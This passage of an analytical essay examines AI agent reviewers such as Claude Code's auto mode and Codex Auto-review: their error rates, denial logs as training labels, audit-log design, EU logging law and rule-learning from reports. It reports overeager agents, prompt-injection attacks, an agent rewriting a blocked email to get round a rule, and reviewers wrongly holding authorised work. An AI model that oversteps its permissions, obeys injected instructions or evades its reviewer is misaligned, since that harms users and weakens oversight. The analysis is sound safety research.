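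Neither company's account of its reviewer describes training an agent or a reviewer on these denials. Serdar and Mertayak (2026) also note in *SteerBench-Work*, a benchmark for reviewers, that neither company has released an open recipe for training a reviewer. Anthropic's terms allow training on coding sessions from consumers who have agreed to it, and those sessions presumably include denials, but this doesn't show that anyone has used the denials as labels. Training an agent directly against its reviewer's verdicts could make those verdicts less informative about whether the agent's actions are safe.

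Anthropic discloses one use of denials. It built a test set of 52 overeager actions that an employee had denied or somebody had flagged afterward, and used the set both to measure auto mode and to tune it.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on those 52 actions, on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The full reviewer runs the second pass only on actions the fast pass flags.

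| Test set | Error measured | Fast pass alone | Full reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most false positives but also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

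The 17% corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, even if the cases are a fair sample of overeager actions. They probably aren't, because somebody had to notice each one. The set may therefore lean toward obvious dangers, which would make the reviewer look better than it is. Anthropic also tuned the fast pass and compared different inputs for the reviewer on this set, so the rate on fresh cases could be higher. However, these figures come from the original version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has since added rules and context.

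Anthropic's most precise estimate of its error rate comes from the 1,000 synthetic attempts. They give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it applies to invented cases of a single kind of harm.

Tests with other kinds of cases give very different results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the false negative rate in that test as 81%. Serdar and Mertayak instead gave 30 model configurations 106 workplace decisions with enough evidence to settle each one. The models wrongly allowed only 1.0% of the unsafe actions but wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised ones.

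Some of those mistakes occurred because a permissible action looked like a harmful one. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 configurations correctly held the action. In a matching scenario, the agent has one notice to send, with signed confirmation that it is lawful and accurate, and 24 of the 30 still held it. A reviewer trained on denials like these could learn that debt notices are forbidden, rather than that sending them requires legal authority.

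### Most denials are false alarms

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer with a 17% false negative rate stops about 8 of them. If it also stops 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, that adds about 40 denials, so only about one in six of the 48 denials is a near miss.

The uncertainty about the 17% hardly affects this conclusion. At 9% the reviewer would stop 9 dangerous actions and at 30% it would stop 7, with 40 false alarms either way. The share of actions that are dangerous matters far more. If it were 100 in 10,000, the reviewer would stop 83 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones, so two thirds of denials would be correct. If it were 1 in 10,000, nearly all denials would be wrong.

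Neither company reports the true share, and it must vary a lot with the work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset and had a model continue each one toward a situation that might lead an agent to overstep. They tested three agents in three such situations. The behaviour they were looking for appeared in between 1 and 94 of 100 runs, depending mostly on the situation.

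A high number of denials is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is preventing harm. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective. But with a 0.4% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 26 harmless actions is 1 − 0.996²⁶, or about 10%. If Gusto's sessions average about 26 actions, roughly 10% of them would include a denial even if no action were dangerous.

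Penalising the agent for every denial would teach it 40 wrong lessons for every 8 right ones. The errors wouldn't cancel out, because false alarms tend to repeat. Anthropic tells users that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the reviewer lacks context about it. An agent penalised for those denials might learn to avoid the storage of the user's own company.

The same problem applies to Codex. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on real requests that OpenAI employees had approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. If it denied the 720 reviewed actions in the snapshot at the same 0.9% rate, there would be 6 or 7 denials, and the snapshot shows 7. Users might therefore have approved every action that was denied. Several of those actions could still have been dangerous, since users approve dangerous actions too. The 4 cases in which Codex found a safer alternative don't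 show whether the denials were correct, because an agent can also find another route after a mistaken denial.

OpenAI also had to use synthetic tests to measure false negatives, because dangerous actions are too rare in its internal traffic. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). The 99.3% figure covers running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional missed actions were not serious enough to block.

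Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 other injection scenarios ten times each. Auto-review reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, although OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so auto mode had very few attacks left to stop.

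If Anthropic's server returns no verdict, for example because of a timeout, Claude Code denies the action to be safe. Anthropic notes that the hook for denials runs in these cases too, so a company that logged only "denied" would mix network faults with near misses. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

### Human approvals are weaker labels still

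People who approve actions all day are poor judges of them, which is a problem for a developer who wants people to sort good denials from bad ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them but not for what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could never run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the tester had approved and missed 6 that the tester had refused.

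The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no stake in the code, so developers protecting their own projects may do better. The study gives no false positive rate for either side, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, it supports the narrower claim that a person's approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe.

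People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Suppose users refuse 3% of all prompts and 13.6% of dangerous ones. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were for dangerous commands, users would refuse about 300 prompts, of which one or two would be dangerous. This estimate is rough because it combines data from paid testers and ordinary users, but it suggests that false alarms would make up a far larger share of human refusals than of auto mode's denials.

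Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A rejected plan may be a better label than a refused command because a plan describes what the agent is trying to do, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about these habits and found that those who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without looking closely, which makes their approvals less reliable.

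Careful labelling doesn't remove all disagreement either. When three people labelled Serdar and Mertayak's scenarios, the majority label matched the official answer 87.7% of the time. Using the majority labels instead of the official answers would have raised the models' rate of wrongly held actions from 28.1% to 41.1%. A developer who trains on denials has to decide whose judgement the labels should represent.

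### The dangerous actions that ran

In the earlier example, about 2 of the 10 dangerous actions get past the reviewer and so never enter a record of denials. User corrections don't make up for this, because a user who retries a denied action or adds a trusted destination is almost always telling the reviewer to block less. A reviewer that learned only from these corrections would become more permissive, even if it already missed too many dangerous actions.

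Some actions get no verdict. According to Machine Heart, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something in Ji and colleagues' test never reached the classifier because auto mode allowed them as file edits. A developer who kept every verdict, including approvals, would still have no record of these decisions.

Checking approved actions at random would find very few misses. The reviewer in the example approves about 9,950 actions, and a random check of 1,000 would have about a one in six chance of including a dangerous one. A developer could instead check the actions on which the two passes disagreed. By Anthropic's figures, the fast pass would flag about 860 actions and the second pass would then clear about 810 of them, including one dangerous action. Checking those 810 would find misses at about seven times the rate of a random check. But the developer would have to examine the content of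 hundreds of harmless actions to find a single miss, and would not find the dangerous actions that the fast pass had cleared.

When dangerous actions are planted, the developer doesn't have to search for them, because it already knows which actions are dangerous. Anthropic did this in a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and what uncommitted work it contains. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

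Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks that it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic fixed general weaknesses and not only the examples it received.

The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't estimate how often auto mode misses an agent's ordinary mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false positives. Although the attacks were synthetic, the sessions around them were real, so even this method may need permission to use someone's code.

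### Asking users for the content

Consent is the most direct way to get real near misses with their content intact. People with a Free, Pro or Max account can choose whether Anthropic may train models on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree, and normally for 30 days if they don't. Under commercial terms, Anthropic doesn't train on a customer's code or prompts unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes one way to opt in. An administrator enrols the whole organisation, and if the organisation later leaves, Anthropic stores the data it already has for up to two years.

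Consent can also cover a single session and a single purpose. After rating a session, a user may see a request to share the transcript with Anthropic. If the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the conversation and the raw session log. Anthropic keeps them for up to six months and cannot use them to train its models. The user can therefore help engineers understand a mistaken block without providing a training signal.

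Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use consumer conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses, even if the user hasn't agreed to general training. The page doesn't say whether a denial in auto mode can cause such a flag.

When a user agrees to share a full session, the developer gets details that short records leave out. With the full session, someone at the wholesale firm's provider could see that the agent had mistaken a customer table for a sales summary. But the analyst who clicks "yes" would also be sharing the details of 2,140 customers who had not consented. Before uploading a session through the session survey, Claude Code removes known patterns of API keys and tokens but leaves file contents as they are. "Heron-2026" doesn't look like an API key, so it would probably be uploaded.

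People who agree to share their data may also differ from those who don't. Anthropic faced this problem when it compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged and that came from accounts opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

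These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 10. If it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode was no safer. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates that would rule this out. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison fits the tester study, but it is weaker evidence than that study that auto mode caused the difference.

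Consent can also change which near misses a developer sees. Suppose there are 10,000 hobby sessions with 10 near misses, and 10,000 company sessions with 100. If 60% of hobbyists opt in but only 5% of companies do, the developer receives about 6 hobby cases and 5 company cases. Companies had 91% of the near misses but supply only 45% of the sample. A reviewer trained on that sample might protect personal projects well but still be poor at recognising a customer database.

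The developer could correct the proportions by counting each company case 20 times, as long as it knows the opt-in rates. But 5 cases cannot show everything that happened in 100, and the companies that agreed may be the ones with the least to hide. If hospitals never opt in, no weighting can recover an incident that happens only in hospitals. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law also start sessions in manual mode by default, so many of their dangerous actions would never reach the automatic reviewer.

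## Audit logs that leave out the content

A hospital that never shares a transcript can still log the time, rule and decision when its reviewer stops an action, without recording the material that made the action dangerous. SafeAI's *Audit Logging* describes a software kit that works this way by default. The kit scans text entering an agent, leaving it, and passing between the agent and its tools. For each decision to allow, block, redact or ask for approval, it logs a hash of the text instead of the text itself. Developers can choose to store the raw text, but the documentation tells them not to in production.

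### One entry, field by field

Suppose the wholesale firm ran SafeAI and added three fields of its own. The stopped upload might leave this entry:

```
timestamp:      2026-10-07 10:42:16
agent_id:       sales-assistant
session_id:     sess-4471
boundary:       tool_request
phase:          intercept
data_tags:      personal.pii
policy_name:    no-customer-data-to-public-sites
action:         block
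reason:         Customer data must not go to public sites
content_hash:   9f2c61...e71b

tool:           shell             (added)
destination:    public website    (added)
expires:        2027-01-05        (added)
```

The time, agent and session let the firm connect this entry with others from the same task. No field names the analyst who made the request, so the firm would have to look up the session in its sign-in records. Many organisations could not do that. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

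The boundary and phase show that SafeAI caught the text in a tool call before the call ran, but they don't identify the tool. If the added field showed that most blocked uploads came from shell commands, the firm might avoid the problem by giving the agent a proper file-sharing tool.

The data tags come from SafeAI's scanner. This entry has a tag for personal data but none for a password, because a scanner that looks for familiar patterns could easily miss "Heron-2026". Somebody reading the full transcript could notice the password later and change it, but if only the log is kept, nobody can correct the scanner's mistake or tell that a live password passed through the agent.

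A reader needs the destination type to understand the block, since sending the same table to the firm's own accountant might be fine. An exact web address would help an investigator more, but addresses sometimes contain access tokens or people's names.

The firm can use the rule and the decision to count blocks by rule and spot a rule that fires suspiciously often. SecureAuth's *Agent Trail*, the documentation for a commercial log of agent activity, describes entries that also name the rule behind each block. SecureAuth blocks any call that matches no rule, so an empty rule field is informative too. But the log files blocked calls under "Tool Failed", along with ordinary errors and calls that exceeded a usage limit. A firm that counted all "Tool Failed" entries as near misses would have the same problem as one that counted Claude Code's timeouts.

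SafeAI takes the reason from the rule, so that reason has the same strength and weakness as the rule names in Claude Code. SafeAI also offers an AI feature that suggests an explanation for an entry, but any cause it gives would be a guess because it reads only the entry's metadata.

SafeAI deletes every entry after the same set period, 90 days by default. Giving each entry its own expiry date would let the firm keep serious cases longer. Ezell and colleagues recommend something similar for full logs, with longer retention where an agent makes purchases, helps with financial decisions or reads weapons-related material.

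### What a fingerprint can match

SafeAI computes its fingerprint with SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. An auditor who finds the upload command in a backup can therefore hash it to confirm that SafeAI stopped that exact command, and the firm can tell when two blocked commands were identical without storing either.

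However, fingerprints match only when the texts are identical. If the agent had tried again with one row fewer, the new fingerprint would have looked unrelated to the old one. For the same reason, a model can't learn from fingerprints what customer tables have in common. A fingerprint can support a rule that blocks the same text again, but not one that blocks similar texts.

Hashing smaller pieces finds more matches. If the firm fingerprinted each password separately, it could recognise "Heron-2026" in a different command next month. But smaller pieces are easier to guess. In one of SafeAI's own examples, an agent's output is just "SSN: " followed by a nine-digit US Social Security number. An attacker who stole the log and knew the format could try all one billion nine-digit numbers in 100 seconds, at ten million guesses a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage. The attacker could also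 pick out entries worth guessing, because their tags show that they contain personal data.

The fingerprint of the whole upload command is much safer, because the attacker would have to reproduce all 2,140 rows exactly. Anyone who remembered last year's password would need only one guess to match a separate fingerprint of the password.

Adding a random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing stops attackers from preparing a single list of hashes that works on every log. But if the salt is stored with the hash, an attacker can still guess the text of one entry at a time. If every entry has its own salt, identical texts no longer produce the same hash.

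### Keyed hashes and destroyed keys

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the computation. The usual method, HMAC, applies the hash function twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here m is the text, H is the hash function, K₁ and K₂ are two values derived from the secret key K, and ‖ joins two strings. Someone who steals the log but not the key cannot check guesses at the text, even if it is only a nine-digit number, without also guessing the key, and a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

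The protection doesn't work against anyone who has the key, so the firm would want a separate service that computes fingerprints without revealing the key. It would also want to limit how many requests each employee can make, because otherwise a curious employee could submit a billion numbers to the service.

The firm also has to decide how widely and for how long to use each key. With one key for the whole company, it can see that two departments nearly leaked the same password. Changing the key every month limits the damage from a stolen key, but the firm can't match a password from October with the same password in November. Two companies with different keys can't compare fingerprints, which rules out a simple way to pool near misses. If the firm destroys a key, the fingerprints made with it can still be matched with one another, but nobody can test a new text against them.

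The firm could also delete content by destroying an encryption key. It would encrypt each full transcript with a separate key and store it beside the content-free entry. Until the expiry date, an authorised investigator could decrypt and read the transcript. The firm would then destroy the key, making the transcript unreadable. This is more reliable than trying to delete every copy of a transcript from backups and archives, provided that nobody has copied the key or saved the decrypted text.

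Destroying the key also avoids a conflict between deleting content and protecting the log from tampering. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But if the chain covers the encrypted bytes, the firm can destroy the key and leave the chain intact.

| What the firm keeps | What an auditor can prove |
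|---|---|
| Plain hash | That a text somebody produces later is exactly the one the reviewer stopped |
| Keyed hash, key available | The same, but only with the key or the key holder's help |
| Keyed hash, key destroyed | That two old entries under the same key involved the same text |
| Encrypted transcript, key available | What the agent proposed, and whether the reviewer judged it correctly |
| Encrypted transcript, key destroyed | That the encrypted record existed and, if it is in a protected chain, that nobody has altered it |

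These proofs depend on the log being trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks protection in four levels, from none through append-only storage and a hash chain to digital signatures that outsiders can check. With a chain alone, a firm that controls all of it could change an entry and recompute every later link. The firm could prevent this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log cannot show that nobody altered it beforehand. SafeAI's documentation describes fingerprints of content but no chain or signatures for the entries, so an auditor would have to trust whoever ran the database.

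### Action coverage and record fidelity

Nian and colleagues also define two measures of how much of an agent's behaviour an auditor can reconstruct. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that left any trace:

coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

Relevant actions include tool calls, file operations, requests to outside services and approvals. Record fidelity concerns only the actions that left a trace. For each one, an auditor lists the fewest fields needed to reconstruct its outward effect and works out what share of them the log contains. Fidelity is the average of these shares:

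fidelity = average of (needed fields in the log ÷ needed fields)

The agent took roughly five relevant actions in the firm's session: it listed the folder, opened the customer file, proposed the upload, opened the real summary and put it in the private folder. For the upload, the needed fields are reasonably the time, agent, tool, destination, content and decision. SafeAI's standard entry has the time, agent and decision, so its fidelity is 3/6. The two added fields for tool and destination raise that to 5/6, or 4/6 if the auditor needs the exact address. The fingerprint doesn't count as content, because nobody can reconstruct the table from it.

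| Log | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SafeAI entry for the blocked upload only | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Entry with tool and destination type, blocked upload only | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| The same fields for all five actions | 1 | 0.83 |
| Full transcript | 1 | 1 |

The third row assumes that each of the other actions also lacks one in six needed fields. SafeAI logs allowed actions as well as blocked ones, so the firm could reach full coverage by sending every tool call through it.

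Four more content-free entries would expose very little, but they would show that the agent opened a file with personal data shortly before the upload. Entries for allowed actions would also help the firm find the reviewer's false negatives, which never appear in a log of blocks. If customer data turned up on a public site, the firm could search for the allowed upload that put it there.

A fidelity of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks because the measure gives every field equal weight, so losing the content lowers the score only as much as losing the time. The log gives an auditor nearly everything needed to check whether the agent sent customer data to a public site, but almost nothing to explain why it chose that file. The score also depends on someone's choice of which fields are needed.

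Nian and colleagues prove that if a log never records a field that a machine-checkable rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. For example, an auditor cannot check the rule "no customer data may go to a public site" from SafeAI's standard entry, because the entry has no destination. The entry does name the rule that SafeAI applied, but that only repeats the reviewer's own conclusion, which the auditor is supposed to check.

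A log may also fail to show how an agent responded to a block. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a human approves the second version. A log with only the final email can't show whether the agent fixed the problem or got around the rule. The wholesale firm's log would have both events, linked by the session, but it might still not show which happened. A command that put the customer table, rather than the summary, in the private folder would have a different fingerprint from the blocked command, but so would a command that shared the right file. The firm could tell the two apart only if it also fingerprinted each file and the agent hadn't changed the file.

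Nian and colleagues do not report coverage or fidelity for any real system. Their evidence is more indirect:

- They scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and found 617 possible security flaws. In 64% of them, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These are flaws in security, not measurements of logging. The raw count may also be too high: when they scanned a seventh project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.
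- They describe Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, chained records. It stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so detailed logging need not slow an agent noticeably.
- They tested a way to work out which agent wrote which part of a text after the logs have gone, using statistical patterns that the agents embed as they write. It correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text in ordinary conditions. With all the agents' identifiers removed, that fell to between 21% and 25%.

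The same research group built all three tools. The results also offer little support for content-free logs. Aegis achieves high fidelity by storing the full arguments and output of every call. For the wholesale firm, that would include the whole customer table. The attribution method works only if the agents' text still exists somewhere. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with privacy and say they have not established which privacy protections would leave a log good enough for an audit.

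### Full logs or a separate view for each reader

Ezell and colleagues' argument for full logs also applies to plans that an agent considered and rejected. A full log could show the firm that the agent had considered the safer option, the private folder, and dismissed it as slower. If the agent had never considered the folder, a clearer instruction might be enough.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA took a similar view, based on experience with ordinary software, in the logging guidance it published for federal agencies in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance warns that logs reduced to summaries can prove inadequate when an analyst starts to investigate. It treats an AI system's output about a log as derived data and tells agencies to preserve the link to the original record, so that people can check and challenge the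 output. A log entry that omits the content can't provide that link if the original no longer exists.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log is an attractive target for attackers because it may hold the task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and access credentials. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, add that most readers don't need all this. A developer may need the whole sequence of steps, while an auditor needs the permissions and the version of the policy in force. A customer whose data the agent touched may need only the action that involved them, the organisation responsible and a way to get a mistake corrected. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each reader a separate view, with the same identifier for the action in every view.

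They also question whether richer logs make organisations more answerable. Of the 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents that they examined, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only 2 clearly described a way to undo or repair the effects and only 1 a way for people to challenge an action. One person did most of the coding of the documents, which may leave out controls that exist. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that developers have put more work into recording actions than into correcting them, or at least have written more about recording.

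SecureAuth's product shows administrators which rule blocked a call but gives users a reduced version without the rule, so users will find it hard to argue that the rule was wrong. Surapani and colleagues sketch a better arrangement. In their example, a calendar invitation contains a hidden request to email someone's salary details to an outside address. The system denies the agent's attempts and records the redacted arguments, the rule that applied and the untrusted sources that influenced the call. The user sees a readable version of this record and can confirm the denial, approve the action once or allow a narrower one.

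Listing the sources would make the wholesale firm's entry more useful. If the entry included "requested: sales summary" and "source: customer table", anyone could see the mismatch without seeing customers' names. The entry would not explain why the agent confused the files. The example is also only an illustration, and nobody has shown how reliably software could fill in the source field.

The two positions are fairly close. Separate views limit who can see the content, but somebody still has to keep the record from which software produces them. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period for keeping full logs, with an extension if an investigation needs one. A firm could satisfy much of both positions by keeping an encrypted transcript for a few weeks and a content-free entry for longer. However, somebody would have to recognise an important near miss before the key is deleted.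 The figures for Claude Code suggest that most denials are false alarms, so an overworked firm could easily let the transcripts of the interesting ones expire.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with enough traceability for their intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. *Article 19* requires providers of these systems to keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) also sets a six-month minimum for organisations that use these systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's guide to record-keeping.

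None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable a few days before that, and the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

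The wholesale firm's sales assistant would probably not be high-risk. Surapani and colleagues note that even in a listed field, the Act exempts systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work without materially influencing a decision, but never systems that profile individuals. If the firm used the same agent to rank job applicants, the rules would very likely apply.

In that case the main problem would be that the entry is deleted too soon. SafeAI keeps entries for 90 days by default and SecureAuth for three months, both about half the legal minimum. SafeAI's users can change the setting, and SecureAuth's users can forward events to another system before deletion. But a firm that relied on either default would no longer have the entry if an auditor asked for it after six months.

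The content-free format itself might be acceptable. The Act sets out what a log must achieve and, for most systems, lets the provider choose the fields. One purpose is to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and an entry such as "customer data, public website, blocked" does that. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data are an exception. Their logs must include the input data that led to a match, so a hash would not be enough.

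### Minimisation, storage and erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The firm could defend a content-free entry under both principles much more easily than a second copy of 2,140 people's debts.

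The GDPR still applies to the entry, because the time, agent and session can identify the analyst to anyone with the sign-in records. If the firm fingerprinted customer numbers with a key, the fingerprints would still be personal data for the firm, because it could test which customer each one belonged to. In a 2014 opinion, EU data protection authorities classed hashing as a way to disguise identities rather than to make data anonymous.

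Leaving out the content helps most with the right to erasure. If a customer asks the firm to erase their data and the firm has no valid reason to refuse, a full transcript would require it to find and remove the customer's row from the text the agent read, the upload command, and every backup. The content-free entry has no row to remove. If the transcripts were encrypted, the firm could destroy the key, but that would erase the entire session to remove one person's data. The GDPR doesn't specify whether destroying a key counts as erasure, and the argument that it does is weaker if a copy of the key might exist.

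The firm may refuse to erase data it needs to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. This could protect logs that the AI Act requires, but the Act's six-month minimum applies only if data protection law does not provide otherwise, so the two laws partly refer to each other. A log with very little personal data mostly avoids this conflict.

Other GDPR duties are harder to meet with so little information. Customers have a right to know what personal data the firm holds about them and how it has used it, but the entry can't show whether a particular customer was in the table. If the reviewer had let the upload through, the firm would normally have had 72 hours to notify the authorities and, where possible, tell them roughly how many people were affected. The entry lacks that number, and adding "people affected: about 2,000" would supply it with almost no loss of privacy for anyone.

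If the firm stored a keyed fingerprint of every customer number in the table, it could tell any customer who asked whether they were affected. But the log entry would then contain 2,140 pieces of pseudonymized personal data, and each customer could claim the right to have theirs erased.

### When a court suspends deletion

A court can order a company to keep logs past their scheduled deletion date. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. It also covered business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, unless they had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt.

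OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

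A similar order would forbid the wholesale firm from destroying its encryption keys on schedule, and destroying them anyway could count as destroying evidence. The firm might then have to keep encrypted transcripts with a 30-day limit for months or years, and the other side might obtain some of them. Content that the firm never stored is much harder for a court to reach, as the exemption for ZDR customers suggests.

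The firm would also have less evidence to defend itself. If a customer sued over a leaked balance, the entry would show that SafeAI blocked an upload of personal data that morning, but not whether the upload included the customer's balance or whether the leak came from somewhere else.

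## How LiSA turns reported errors into reusable rules

A reviewer that blocks a harmless upload will block it again, even if the mistake is logged, unless somebody retrains the reviewer or gives it a new rule. *LiSA* describes software that writes these rules automatically. The reviewer is a small model whose weights stay fixed. When users report its mistakes, a larger model turns the reports into short rules in plain English, and the small model reads the relevant ones before each later decision. Because the rules are stored outside the weights, people can read, correct or delete them.

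LiSA learns only from mistakes that users report, which can include harmful actions that the reviewer let through. The wholesale firm's reviewer was right to stop the upload, so nobody would report the decision and LiSA would learn nothing from it. To include the case, the firm would have to enter it by hand, with "refuse" as the correct decision.

### From a report to a rule

A report contains the scenario, the reviewer's decision and the correct decision. At the end of each day, LiSA gives all the new reports to the larger model and prompts it to write at most three general rules that contain no names or wording from the cases. Each rule has a title, a short description and a recommended decision. One rule from the tests lets people in confidential roles share public information, such as event schedules, if they disclose nothing protected.

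After a few days, many of the rules overlap. LiSA converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It groups rules with similar embeddings, keeps one from each group word for word, and adds up the group's evidence.

When a new action arrives, LiSA uses embeddings to find the rules closest to it. The reviewer sees at most four rules and five similar past cases. It marks each rule "apply", "skip", "override" or "uncertain" and then decides. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the reviewer decides as it would have without LiSA.

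### Five reports before a rule takes effect

A rule based on one report may be wrong, so LiSA counts the reports that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. It treats the rule's true accuracy, θ, as unknown and starts by assuming that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After the reports, θ has this probability distribution:

θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

LiSA's confidence in the rule is the 5th percentile of this distribution, so there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is higher. The reviewer sees a general rule only if the confidence is at least 0.55. For a rule with no contradictions, the formula is simple:

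confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule scores 0.22 with one supporting report, 0.549 with four and 0.607 with five, so it takes effect after the fifth. If one report contradicts the rule, it needs seven supporting reports. The simpler score s/(s + c), the share of reports that agree, would give a new rule a perfect score after one supporting report.

*LiSA* proves that the expected error of any rule in use is at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%. This is a weak guarantee for a safety rule, but the bound is loose. For example, a rule with five supporting reports and no contradictions has an expected error of 1/7, or about 14%.

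A bigger problem is that LiSA starts a new rule's count with every report from that day that has the same correct decision, even if the report is about something else. If the firm's users report five wrongly blocked actions on five unrelated subjects in one day, a rule about any one of them starts with five supporting reports and takes effect immediately. Merging similar rules from the same day can inflate the count further, because each rule's count includes the same reports. One published rule has 170 supporting reports, although each simulation had at most 500 cases and produced reports only for errors. LiSA probably counted many of those reports more than once.

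### When reports conflict

General rules work badly when similar cases need different decisions. Suppose a rule covers 10% of all actions, and the reviewer should refuse 30% of those and allow the rest. Any single decision for the whole group will be wrong at least this often:

P(group) × min(share to refuse, share to allow) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

More specific rules could therefore prevent errors on at most 3% of all actions. If every case in the group needed the same decision, more specific rules could prevent no errors, so LiSA writes them, as "local rules", only for groups of similar cases whose reports include both decisions, allow and refuse. It fills in a template with the group's subject, a recommended decision, the number of cases for each decision, and the details that distinguish the allowed cases from the refused ones.

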